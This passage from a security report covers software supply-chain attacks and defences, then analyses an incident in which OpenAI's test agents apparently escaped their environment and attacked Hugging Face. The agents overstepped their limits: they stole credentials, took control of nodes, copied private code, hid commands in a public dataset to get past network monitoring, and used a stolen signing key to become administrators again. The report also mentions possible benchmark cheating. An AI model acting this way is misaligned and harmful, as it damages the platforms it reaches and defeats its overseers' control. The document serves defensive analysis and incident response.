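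In June 2026 GitHub changed its standard checkout action to reject a stranger's code under the most commonly abused triggers, unless the project opts out. GitHub (2026) says this closes off one of the most common vulnerable patterns.

### Shared caches

A cache can carry malicious code from a job with few permissions to one that can publish. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software. Attackers altered the cache that its release job used, so the project's own pipeline built and published two malicious versions. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first stayed available for about 12 hours. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024) that the malware mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

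Two days later the attackers published two more versions with an old PyPI token. Ultralytics had already adopted a way to publish without stored tokens, but the old token was still valid and stored in its build system. Investigators could tell the two waves apart because only the first had provenance records, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). PyPI removed all four versions.

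TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, had a similar weakness in May 2026. A stranger's pull request ran with the project's permissions and altered the cache. The release job later loaded the altered files. The malicious code then took the job's temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish. The attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

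TanStack stopped using the dangerous trigger, and since June GitHub has prevented less trusted workflows from changing shared caches. The Ultralytics and TanStack attacks were about 17 months apart, so the weakness was well known long before GitHub changed the default.

### Actions and movable tags

In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists which files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Ruiz's *Wake-up call for GitHub Actions!*. The altered version wrote each build's secrets into its log, which anyone can read on public repositories. In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, says the attackers may have got in through another compromised action, reviewdog. The agency told affected projects to install version 46.0.1 or later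 and replace every exposed secret.

*The tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack*, a marketing blog post, reports that 218 projects lost secrets, about 1% of those that used the action. The source is weak, but a small share is plausible because only projects that ran the action during the few days when it was malicious could have lost secrets.

Projects commonly refer to an action by a version tag, and whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code. In the attack on 19 March 2026, the intruder moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's action to malicious code. Pipelines that used those tags ran that code even though nobody had edited their workflow files. The normal security scan still ran afterwards, so the output looked right.

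Pinning an action to a commit's digest prevents such a switch, because different code has a different digest. GitHub also offers immutable releases, but the Trivy case is poor evidence for them. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says in one place that immutability protected the surviving tag, and in another that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers had started from. It also reports that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the tampered tags.

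Aqua found the tampering on 19 March within about three hours, but the attackers returned. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy container images up to the early hours of 23 March. Aqua's commercial product was apparently unaffected because the company builds it away from GitHub, with separate credentials, and reviews new Trivy code before including it.

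### Publishing tokens and worms

Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared on npm in September 2025. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that programmer's own packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to TechRadar's *GitHub is finally tightening up security around npm following multiple attacks*. GitHub also announced that it would require two-factor authentication for publishing from a programmer's computer and make access tokens expire after seven days, according to Cybersecurity Help's *GitHub to update npm publishing after major supply chain attack*.

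Attacks continued despite these measures. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes an August 2026 wave in which one compromised GitHub account helped spread malware across hundreds of packages.

The attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' AI models, has the best published figures. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times over the same period. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Many installations were probably automated, so the number of people affected was much lower than the number of downloads.

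On 11 May 2026, the TanStack malware ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and stole credentials. Grafana replaced the ones it knew about but missed one, and three days later an intruder used it to start copying all the company's repositories. Grafana refused to pay a ransom. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that nobody altered the code, yet its timeline lists malicious commits that staff later reversed. Mandiant, an outside investigator, found no tampering in public organisations or in production code delivered to users, a narrower finding that is easier to reconcile with the timeline.

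Grafana now uses a broker that issues short-lived GitHub tokens with narrow permissions, but long-lived keys remain common elsewhere. In October 2026, attackers stole GitHub tokens and published a malicious package on PyPI using a LiteLLM master key that its owner had failed to revoke, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

A campaign the following month began with 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the attacker used them to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The malware ran in at least 1,806 of these repositories, about 3%, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). The count excludes private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

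### Publishing without stored tokens

PyPI and npm call their form of identity federation "trusted publishing." A project's owner tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the workflow gets a temporary credential each time it runs. According to GitHub, the most effective single measure against these attacks is removing long-lived credentials from build pipelines. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing after the March attacks.

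Trusted publishing, which gives a release job a temporary token, works only if the project also deletes its old tokens. Ultralytics had not, and attackers used one to publish malicious releases. Trusted publishing also can't protect a release job that already contains malicious code. In the TanStack attack, the attackers used the temporary token while it was still valid.

npm introduced a further barrier, staged publishing, in May 2026. The pipeline uploads a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This would stop an intruder who controls only the pipeline. Staged publishing is optional, however, and maintainers who release several times a day may find it tedious.

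Federation can also help an intruder keep access. In the November campaign, the malware added its own federation rules to victims' accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Workflows in the compromised repository could then sign in to Azure even after the victim had replaced every token. Companies recovering from an attack must therefore check their federation rules as well as their keys.

### in-toto and the SLSA levels

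In 2019, Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in-toto, a method for checking every step between source code and a finished product. A project owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the digests of its input and output files. The user's software then checks that the records match the plan.

For example, the check fails if the build step's record gives one digest for a package and the publishing step's record gives a different digest for the package it received, because the package changed in between. It also fails if a step is missing or an unauthorised person signed a step's record. But if the authorised build machine put malicious code in the package, both records contain the same digest and the check passes.

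SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now in version 1.2, uses in-toto's format for signed records but focuses on how well a build system protects itself. SLSA's *Build* sets out the levels, starting with Level 0, which has no requirements.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance that records how somebody built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
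| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The build service also isolates builds from each other and from its signing keys | Tampering during the build |

TanStack's malicious packages carried valid provenance with the correct repository and workflow. npm's standard provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2 (SLSA, 2026), although several reports said the packages met SLSA Level 3. Level 3 forbids one build from altering another's cache, so a system that met it would have blocked the attackers' route.

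Level 2 is still useful because an attacker who uploads an impostor package, or who steals only a publishing token, can't produce provenance from the real repository. But users benefit only if their installer checks for provenance. In the second Ultralytics wave, the missing provenance helped investigators but didn't protect anyone installing the package.

Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by building with a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This makes whoever controls the shared workflow a valuable target.

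### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild a package and compare the result with the published file. If somebody tampered with the original build, the files will differ, unless the rebuilder's machines were compromised in the same way.

Rebuilding the packages from source and comparing them with the published versions could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the published packages did not match the source code, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* explains. But the comparison takes time, and PyPI blocked the releases in about two and a half hours, so a rebuilder would have had to work automatically and quickly to help most users.

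Builds are hard to reproduce because they often include the current time, the order of files on disk or other details that vary between machines. Volunteers for Debian, a version of Linux, have worked on this for more than a decade and can now reproduce most of its packages.

Trained models are much harder to reproduce. Retraining a large one could cost millions of dollars, and small differences in how graphics chips order their calculations can change the weights. Converting a model is easier to check because it shouldn't change the weights. An owner who received a pull request from Hugging Face's safetensors bot could have converted the same model in an isolated container and compared the tensors.

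### Signing models

A digital signature on a model lets users check that the files are the ones the signer approved. OpenSSF released a standard tool for this in 2025. It computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, lists the digests in one document and signs it. Verification fails if anyone changes, adds or removes a file that the signature covers.

The signer can use a private key or Sigstore, a free public service. Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an existing login, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The signer therefore has no permanent key to protect, and a company can search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

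Signing would protect users if an intruder altered a model in a platform's storage but could not sign as the author. The author has to sign the model before uploading it, because a platform that signed whatever was in storage would sign the altered version too. Users also need to know whose signature to expect, since an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account.

### Which link each defence breaks

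| Defence | Link it breaks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before outside code runs | Stranger's pull request to build machine | A harmful change that the approver misses |
| Separate test and release jobs | Outside code to publishing credential | Malicious code in the release job's own tools |
| New machine and isolated cache for each job | One build to the next | Malicious code in the current build |
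| Pinning actions and packages by digest | Altered tag or new release to build machine | A version that was malicious from the start |
| Trusted publishing | Stolen permanent token to registry | Code that runs inside the release job |
| Staged publishing | Compromised pipeline to users | A release that a maintainer approves without checking |
| in-toto | Files altered between steps | A dishonest or compromised authorised step |
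| SLSA Build Level 2, if users verify it | Package from outside the official pipeline to users | Tampering during the build |
| SLSA Build Level 3, if users verify it | One build to another, or to the signing key | Malicious source code or tools |
| Reproducible builds | Compromised build machine to users | Malicious source code |
| Model signing | Altered model in storage to users | Weights that were already bad when the author signed them |
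| Waiting period before updates | New malicious release to users | Tampering that nobody finds during the wait |

Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited three days after a new version's release before proposing it, except for security fixes. This delay would have avoided the malicious Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Telnyx releases, but it would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the malicious Orion updates went unnoticed for months.

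InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports disagreement over whether delays or signatures are better. Signatures did not stop the TanStack packages, and a delay does not stop an attacker from moving an old tag, so a cautious company needs both.

### What provenance cannot show

Provenance can show which pipeline built a package and from which version of the source, but not whether that source is free of malicious code. In the xz-utils case of 2024, a contributor spent about two years earning trust in a widely used compression project, became a maintainer and then added a backdoor to its releases. Accurate provenance for those releases would still have named the real project and its authorised maintainer.

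The same limit applies to Hugging Face. If the agents had merged their pull request in July 2026 and the pipeline had published the result, the package could have carried genuine provenance from Hugging Face's repository. A reproducible build would also have matched the package, because it would have started from the same altered code.

SLSA 1.2 includes a Source Track, which covers how a change entered the code. Its signed records can show whether branch protection was active, who was involved and whether the required reviews took place. A user could then refuse a package built from unreviewed code. This would make stolen GitHub App credentials less useful to an attacker, but a reviewer can still approve a well-disguised backdoor.

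Signed records of a model's training data and code would help trace a problem, but they wouldn't show whether someone had planted misleading examples in the data.

### How many projects use these defences

Adoption is uneven and depends heavily on whether a registry requires it. In 2024, Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues found that signing was nearly universal on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires it, and rare on PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face. PyPI reported that trusted publishing accounted for more than a fifth of file uploads in 2025, a substantial share for an optional feature. Figures for SLSA Level 3 and for signed models are harder to find, although NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025.

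InfoQ points out that many of GitHub's 2026 changes alter defaults instead of adding options. That is probably the right approach, since projects could have avoided the dangerous trigger for years, but many still used it.

### Whether users pin models

Users pin a model by naming an exact commit. If they don't, the loading library fetches whatever version is newest.

Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, report that 99% of the repositories they analysed were misconfigured in this way. They started with the 50,000 top open-source repositories on GitHub and scanned the 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries:

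| Result | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partly safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

The headline figure is therefore right only if it counts partly safe repositories as well as unsafe ones, which brings it to 99.9%. Unsafe repositories alone come to 97%, and almost no repository in the sample pinned every download.

The figure doesn't measure how many projects are in serious danger. The scan counted version tags as unsafe, which is strict but reasonable after what happened to Trivy's tags. It also looked for a pattern in source code, so a repository could fail because of an example or a test that never runs in production. Popular open-source projects may also differ from private company software, and many are libraries whose users choose the model themselves.

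Pinning takes little work for a model that rarely changes. Hinds and Kammel added a check for unpinned downloads to Bandit, a free tool that scans Python code, so a company can find them in its own code automatically. Somebody still has to review each new version before moving the pin, and a project that never moves it will miss corrections.

Some model repositories refer to Python code in a second repository, and the transformers library has a separate setting for pinning that code. A user who pins only the model gets the same weights each time but may run new code from the second repository.

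## Detecting an intrusion and checking what it changed

On 16 July 2026, three days after it cut off the agents, Hugging Face announced that its container images and published packages were clean. A company can support such a claim only if it kept records of what the intruder did and has a trustworthy copy or fingerprint to compare its software with. It also needs those records to notice an intrusion in time to stop it.

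### Which records show each step

Each step from an uploaded file to source control takes place in a different system, so no single log covers them all. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matched the July intrusion to its detection rules for workers, clusters and cloud accounts. The table draws on those matches and adds the steps involving local files, the private network and source control.

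| Step | Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A data file makes a worker read local files | Operating-system record of opened files | A converter opens a file outside its current upload |
| Uploaded code runs on a worker | Record of programs started on the worker | A converter starts a command shell or a download program |
| An intruder uses the node's credentials | Cloud provider's log | Requests from an outside network, or of a kind the node never makes |
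| An intruder moves through the cluster | Kubernetes audit log | New tokens for the storage driver, many secrets read quickly, a privileged pod |
| An outside machine joins the private network | Network provider's log | A build key enrols a machine when no build is running |
| Data leaves | Network flow logs | Unusual destinations, volumes or timing |
| An intruder copies or changes code | Source-control audit log and build history | An App lists or downloads repositories it does not normally use |

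The first step, the HDF5 file read, is the hardest to see because it started no new program and many operators don't record which files a worker opens. Code execution can also be hard to spot, because a template injection runs inside the worker's existing Python process and may do a lot before it starts another program. Elastic warns that the intruder's commands appear in the logs under the worker's legitimate account.

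To detect an intrusion, operators need to know what each worker normally does. This is fairly easy for a converter, which has no reason to open a shell, and much harder for a Space, whose owner may run almost anything. Refused requests are also useful evidence. A converter's account makes the same few requests all day, so a sudden run of refusals usually means a bug or an intruder.

Network records were probably the weakest source of evidence in July. noze points out that the agents sent instructions through reputable public services, which tools that judge traffic by its destination tend to trust. According to OpenAI, a script on the captured workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds. A flow log would show this as a Hugging Face machine contacting Hugging Face. The regular interval is a better clue, although ordinary queue workers also check for jobs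 this way.

According to Elastic, signs of an automated attacker include repeating commands that had already worked, following an expert step with a malformed one, and leaving the names of benchmark tasks in searches. Elastic recommends using these signs only as context for other alerts. That seems right, since a legitimate coding agent can make the same mistakes and a better attacking model may make fewer.

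Decoy credentials are more promising. No real program uses them, so any attempt to log in with one is suspicious, and an agent that tests every key it finds is quite likely to try a decoy. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

### Why nobody was called in time

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security warnings from the daily noise, and says the combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the software connected the signals but rated them too low to call the staff on duty. noze writes that the signals were never connected while the attack was running. ZenML's version fits Hugging Face's account better. Neither ZenML nor noze gives the time of the first alert, so the length of the delay is unclear.

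Hugging Face needs better analysis if the software failed to connect the signals, or better rules about when to alert someone if the software connected them but underrated the result. The company now pages a responder within minutes of a high-severity signal, including on weekends, but this helps only if the software assigns the right severity. ZenML reports that the company also added critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour and a tool that flags tokens used from unexpected places.

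Fixed rules would be a sensible backstop for a few events, such as a storage driver creating a privileged pod, because they don't depend on a model's judgement when a situation is confusing, as it was in July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes, most of which failed.

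Staff may see an alert and still not stop the activity in time. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 19 July, another alert arrived at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and took control of a node.

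OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would probably have helped more than faster paging on 27 June, because staff had already seen the alert. A model-hosting platform could apply the same rule to dataset conversion, where a false alarm would only delay previews for some new datasets.

### How much time responders had

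The agents took 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, an average of about 5.3 a minute over the full day. This is the combined rate of many agents working at once, and it includes some actions outside Hugging Face.

A person can't review events at that rate, but the important steps were hours apart. The table shows the delay from the first file read (04:38 on 11 July) and from the first confirmed command on a worker (16:07).

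| Event | After the file read | After the first confirmed command |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a node | 15 h 15 min | 3 h 46 min |
| Administrator rights on internal clusters | 18 h 5 min | 6 h 36 min |
| Download of private code | 44 h 12 min | 32 h 43 min |
| Last recorded action | 57 h 36 min | 46 h 7 min |

If Delinea is right that the agents were already running commands that morning, the figures in the last column are almost six hours too low. Either way, stopping the dataset workers within 30 minutes of the first confirmed command would very likely have prevented the node takeover. At the day's average pace, the agents would have taken about 160 more actions in that time. The company would still have had to revoke the cloud keys and database password that the file read exposed.

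So the agents' speed doesn't explain why the response came too late in July, but other intrusions leave less time. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a case that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, in which an AI agent got from a public notebook server to the contents of a database in under an hour. A responder who is paged within ten minutes and needs half an hour to understand the alert would barely be in time. For the clearest signs of an intrusion, such as a converter starting a shell, the platform should stop the worker automatically and then page a responder.

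### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,613 recovered actions would need about 294 hours, or 37 eight-hour days. Hugging Face decided to use language models instead, and first tried commercial models hosted by other companies. Those models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable.

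Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. The company says the analysis took hours, when such work usually takes days.

The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their output, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets. Investigators found the rest after recovering the key the agents had used. A company that replaced only the secrets found in the first search would have left the other three-quarters working.

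Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents had left that key in the logs and that the outside machine they worked from still held records of their commands. A more careful intruder would have deleted both. Operators should assume they will have only their own logs, and should copy them continuously to a separate account that no production credential can alter.

Language models can also invent a plausible sequence of events. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) covers the response, and a SANS piece that shares an author with it says that rebuilding from known-good images is better than relying on a "possibly hallucinated attack path". Investigators can reduce this risk by checking each important finding against the original log entry. At Hugging Face they could also compare the agents' records with the platform's.

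The SANS Internet Storm Center advises companies to test their investigation tools on real attack material before they need them, and Hugging Face gives similar advice. A company could test a model on the logs of an old incident in an afternoon. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety filters on hosted models.

### Testing the claim that nothing was changed

Hugging Face's first disclosure said that its container images and packages were "verified clean", but only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces. The second claim is weaker. Hugging Face can compare its own packages with a record of what they should contain, but it has no such record of what millions of users meant to upload.

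| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare published packages and images with their expected digests | A file that somebody replaced after the build | Malicious code that was already in the build; a replaced copy in someone else's cache |
| Compare each registry's releases with the company's own release plans | An extra version published with a stolen credential | A planned release built from altered code |
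| Review commits, branches and workflow files | Unauthorised changes that remain in the code | Code that ran from a branch since deleted; changes under a trusted identity |
| Check the database's audit log | Direct changes to the data | Changes made through a normal application; changes to the database's files by someone who controls the machine |
| Check network flow logs | Large transfers and unfamiliar destinations | Small secrets; data sent through permitted services |

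The expected digests have to come from a record that was made at build time and stored where the intruder couldn't reach it. If an investigator calculates them from the files now in the registry, the comparison only confirms that each file matches itself.

Even a sound digest check verifies only the copy it is run on. Starting on 9 July, OpenAI's agents made the company's internal software cache store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. The publisher's image had not changed, so a check by the publisher would have passed even though OpenAI's machines could have run the substitute. OpenAI found no sign that any of them did. To detect this kind of substitution, users would have to check the digest of the image they receive.

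Reviewing the code can also miss an intrusion. The agents' draft pull request started a build at Hugging Face, and somebody later deleted its branch. An investigator who looked only at the surviving branches and merged commits would find nothing wrong. The audit log should show that the branch existed, and the build history shows what ran. Investigators also need to know whether later jobs reused the build machine or its cache.

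Hugging Face's finding that its flow logs rule out bulk extraction probably applies only to the dataset viewer's database, because OpenAI's timeline describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment on 13 July, including the full history of one code repository. Traffic volume also cannot show whether someone took credentials, because all 136 keys in the production secret object would probably fit in a file smaller than a photograph.

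The tests are much stronger together than alone, because an intruder would have to get past all of them and alter records in several systems. Hugging Face reports results from a good range of tests, covering digests, code review, the database log and flow logs. Customers can repeat very little of this testing, though they can compare a package they downloaded before 9 July with the same version today, or rebuild one from source. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, which makes the two companies' accounts even less independent.

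### The order of recovery

Replacing credentials and rebuilding machines can both fail if a company does them in the wrong order. An intruder who still controls a machine can read any new password placed on it. An intruder who still has a working password can log in to a freshly rebuilt machine. A safer order is:

1. **Contain.** Stop the component that let the intruder in, cut its network connections, and copy logs and disks before wiping anything. Hugging Face shut down the part of the dataset processor that evaluated templates and then cut internal network access, according to ZenML.
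2. **Revoke.** Cancel the old credentials, starting with those that can create others, such as signing keys and keys to the private network.
3. **Rebuild.** Replace the machines using images made before the earliest possible date of entry.
4. **Reissue.** Give new credentials only to the rebuilt machines.
5. **Reopen and watch.** Treat any attempt to use an old credential as a sign that the intruder is still active or that somebody else has a copy.

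Revoking old credentials before issuing new ones interrupts the service, so companies are tempted to run both side by side. Aqua Security's experience with Trivy shows the danger of replacing credentials gradually.

Removing an intruder's footholds one at a time works only if responders find them all. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods, disabled 311 software repositories and deleted 22 administrator accounts, all created or used by agents. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage, which is more reliable after a compromise of that size.

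Stolen keys can also remain usable after a cleanup. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and the code for using it in a readable part of the software cache, where earlier agents had left them. They used the key to become administrators again. OpenAI's timeline records the theft of a signing key on 13 July, a week after the cleanup that followed the first compromise and six days before the next alert. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames that cleanup, but the responders had probably not overlooked the key, because nobody yet knew that the agents had stolen it.

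Hugging Face decided to replace credentials even on clusters that the agents had apparently never entered. A good argument for this is that copies of a stolen key may be anywhere the intruder could write, and replacing the key makes all of them useless.

### How much automated attackers change the risk

Horatau, a security engineer, considers the case an operational failure that people have mistaken for a breakthrough in AI. OpenAI put its vulnerability-finding agents in separate containers, then gave them a shared service with internet access and, in many cases, the same password. noze makes a similar argument about Hugging Face, blaming the shared credential's excessive permissions and two badly stored keys. In 2024, human researchers from Wiz had taken a similar route from an uploaded file to node credentials.

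Hugging Face accepts that a capable human could have found the same flaws, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, makes the stronger claim that the best models without safeguards will find an exploit if one exists. One intrusion can't establish that, because nobody knows which flaws the agents missed.

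Horatau explains why the route existed, while Hugging Face discusses how likely somebody is to find it. That likelihood may rise quickly with automation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a route depends on three weaknesses and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If automation raises each chance to 90%, the total becomes 72.9%. Tripling the chance of finding each weakness therefore makes finding all three 27 times as likely. This assumes the discoveries are independent, but in practice one often helps with the next.

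The agents combined discoveries quickly. Twenty-six minutes after the first file read, credentials from it were on their shared message board, where agents in other test runs could use them. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together towards goals they could not have reached alone. Most of their actions achieved nothing, but an automated attacker loses very little when an attempt fails.

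Some of what the agents did went beyond exploiting ordinary configuration errors. Willison notes that one release of Artifactory, the software-package service the agents escaped through, lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. A company can't fix a flaw nobody has reported, but it can limit what an intruder reaches after exploiting it.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, and soon afterwards documented a version that targeted trained AI models on company networks. Sysdig sells security products, but its account of a complete attack without a human operator is consistent with what happened at Hugging Face.

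SANS Internet Storm Center was more sceptical in July. It wrote that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym, and that OpenAI's disclosure doubled as marketing. The percentage now looks like a poor guide to the risk. OpenAI later reported that, across many attempts, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so they had solved the other 700 (78%) at least once. Single-attempt scores are lower, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. Some of the 700 answers may have come from cheating, and a benchmark task is usually shorter than a real intrusion. Whatever OpenAI's motive for the disclosure, Hugging Face's logs and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read have since confirmed that agents carried out the attack.

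Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI agents only have to excel in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to attackers. July's agents clearly had scale, which is enough to support Hugging Face's conclusion about cost, even if a skilled human team could have matched each step.

Both views lead to the same repairs, such as blocking the metadata service and splitting up shared credentials, but they differ on how long an operator can safely postpone them. A delay like the two years between Wiz's warning about the metadata service and the July intrusion was always careless, but it is much more dangerous when an attacker has the resources to try every pod.

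OpenAI recommends that companies continuously attack their systems with their own AI agents to find such gaps before attackers do. OpenAI sells models for this work, but the advice is reasonable for settings that can change whenever somebody adds a machine. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI tools for all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. A platform with a limited budget could begin with the workers that open strangers' files, testing daily which credentials and internal addresses they can reach.
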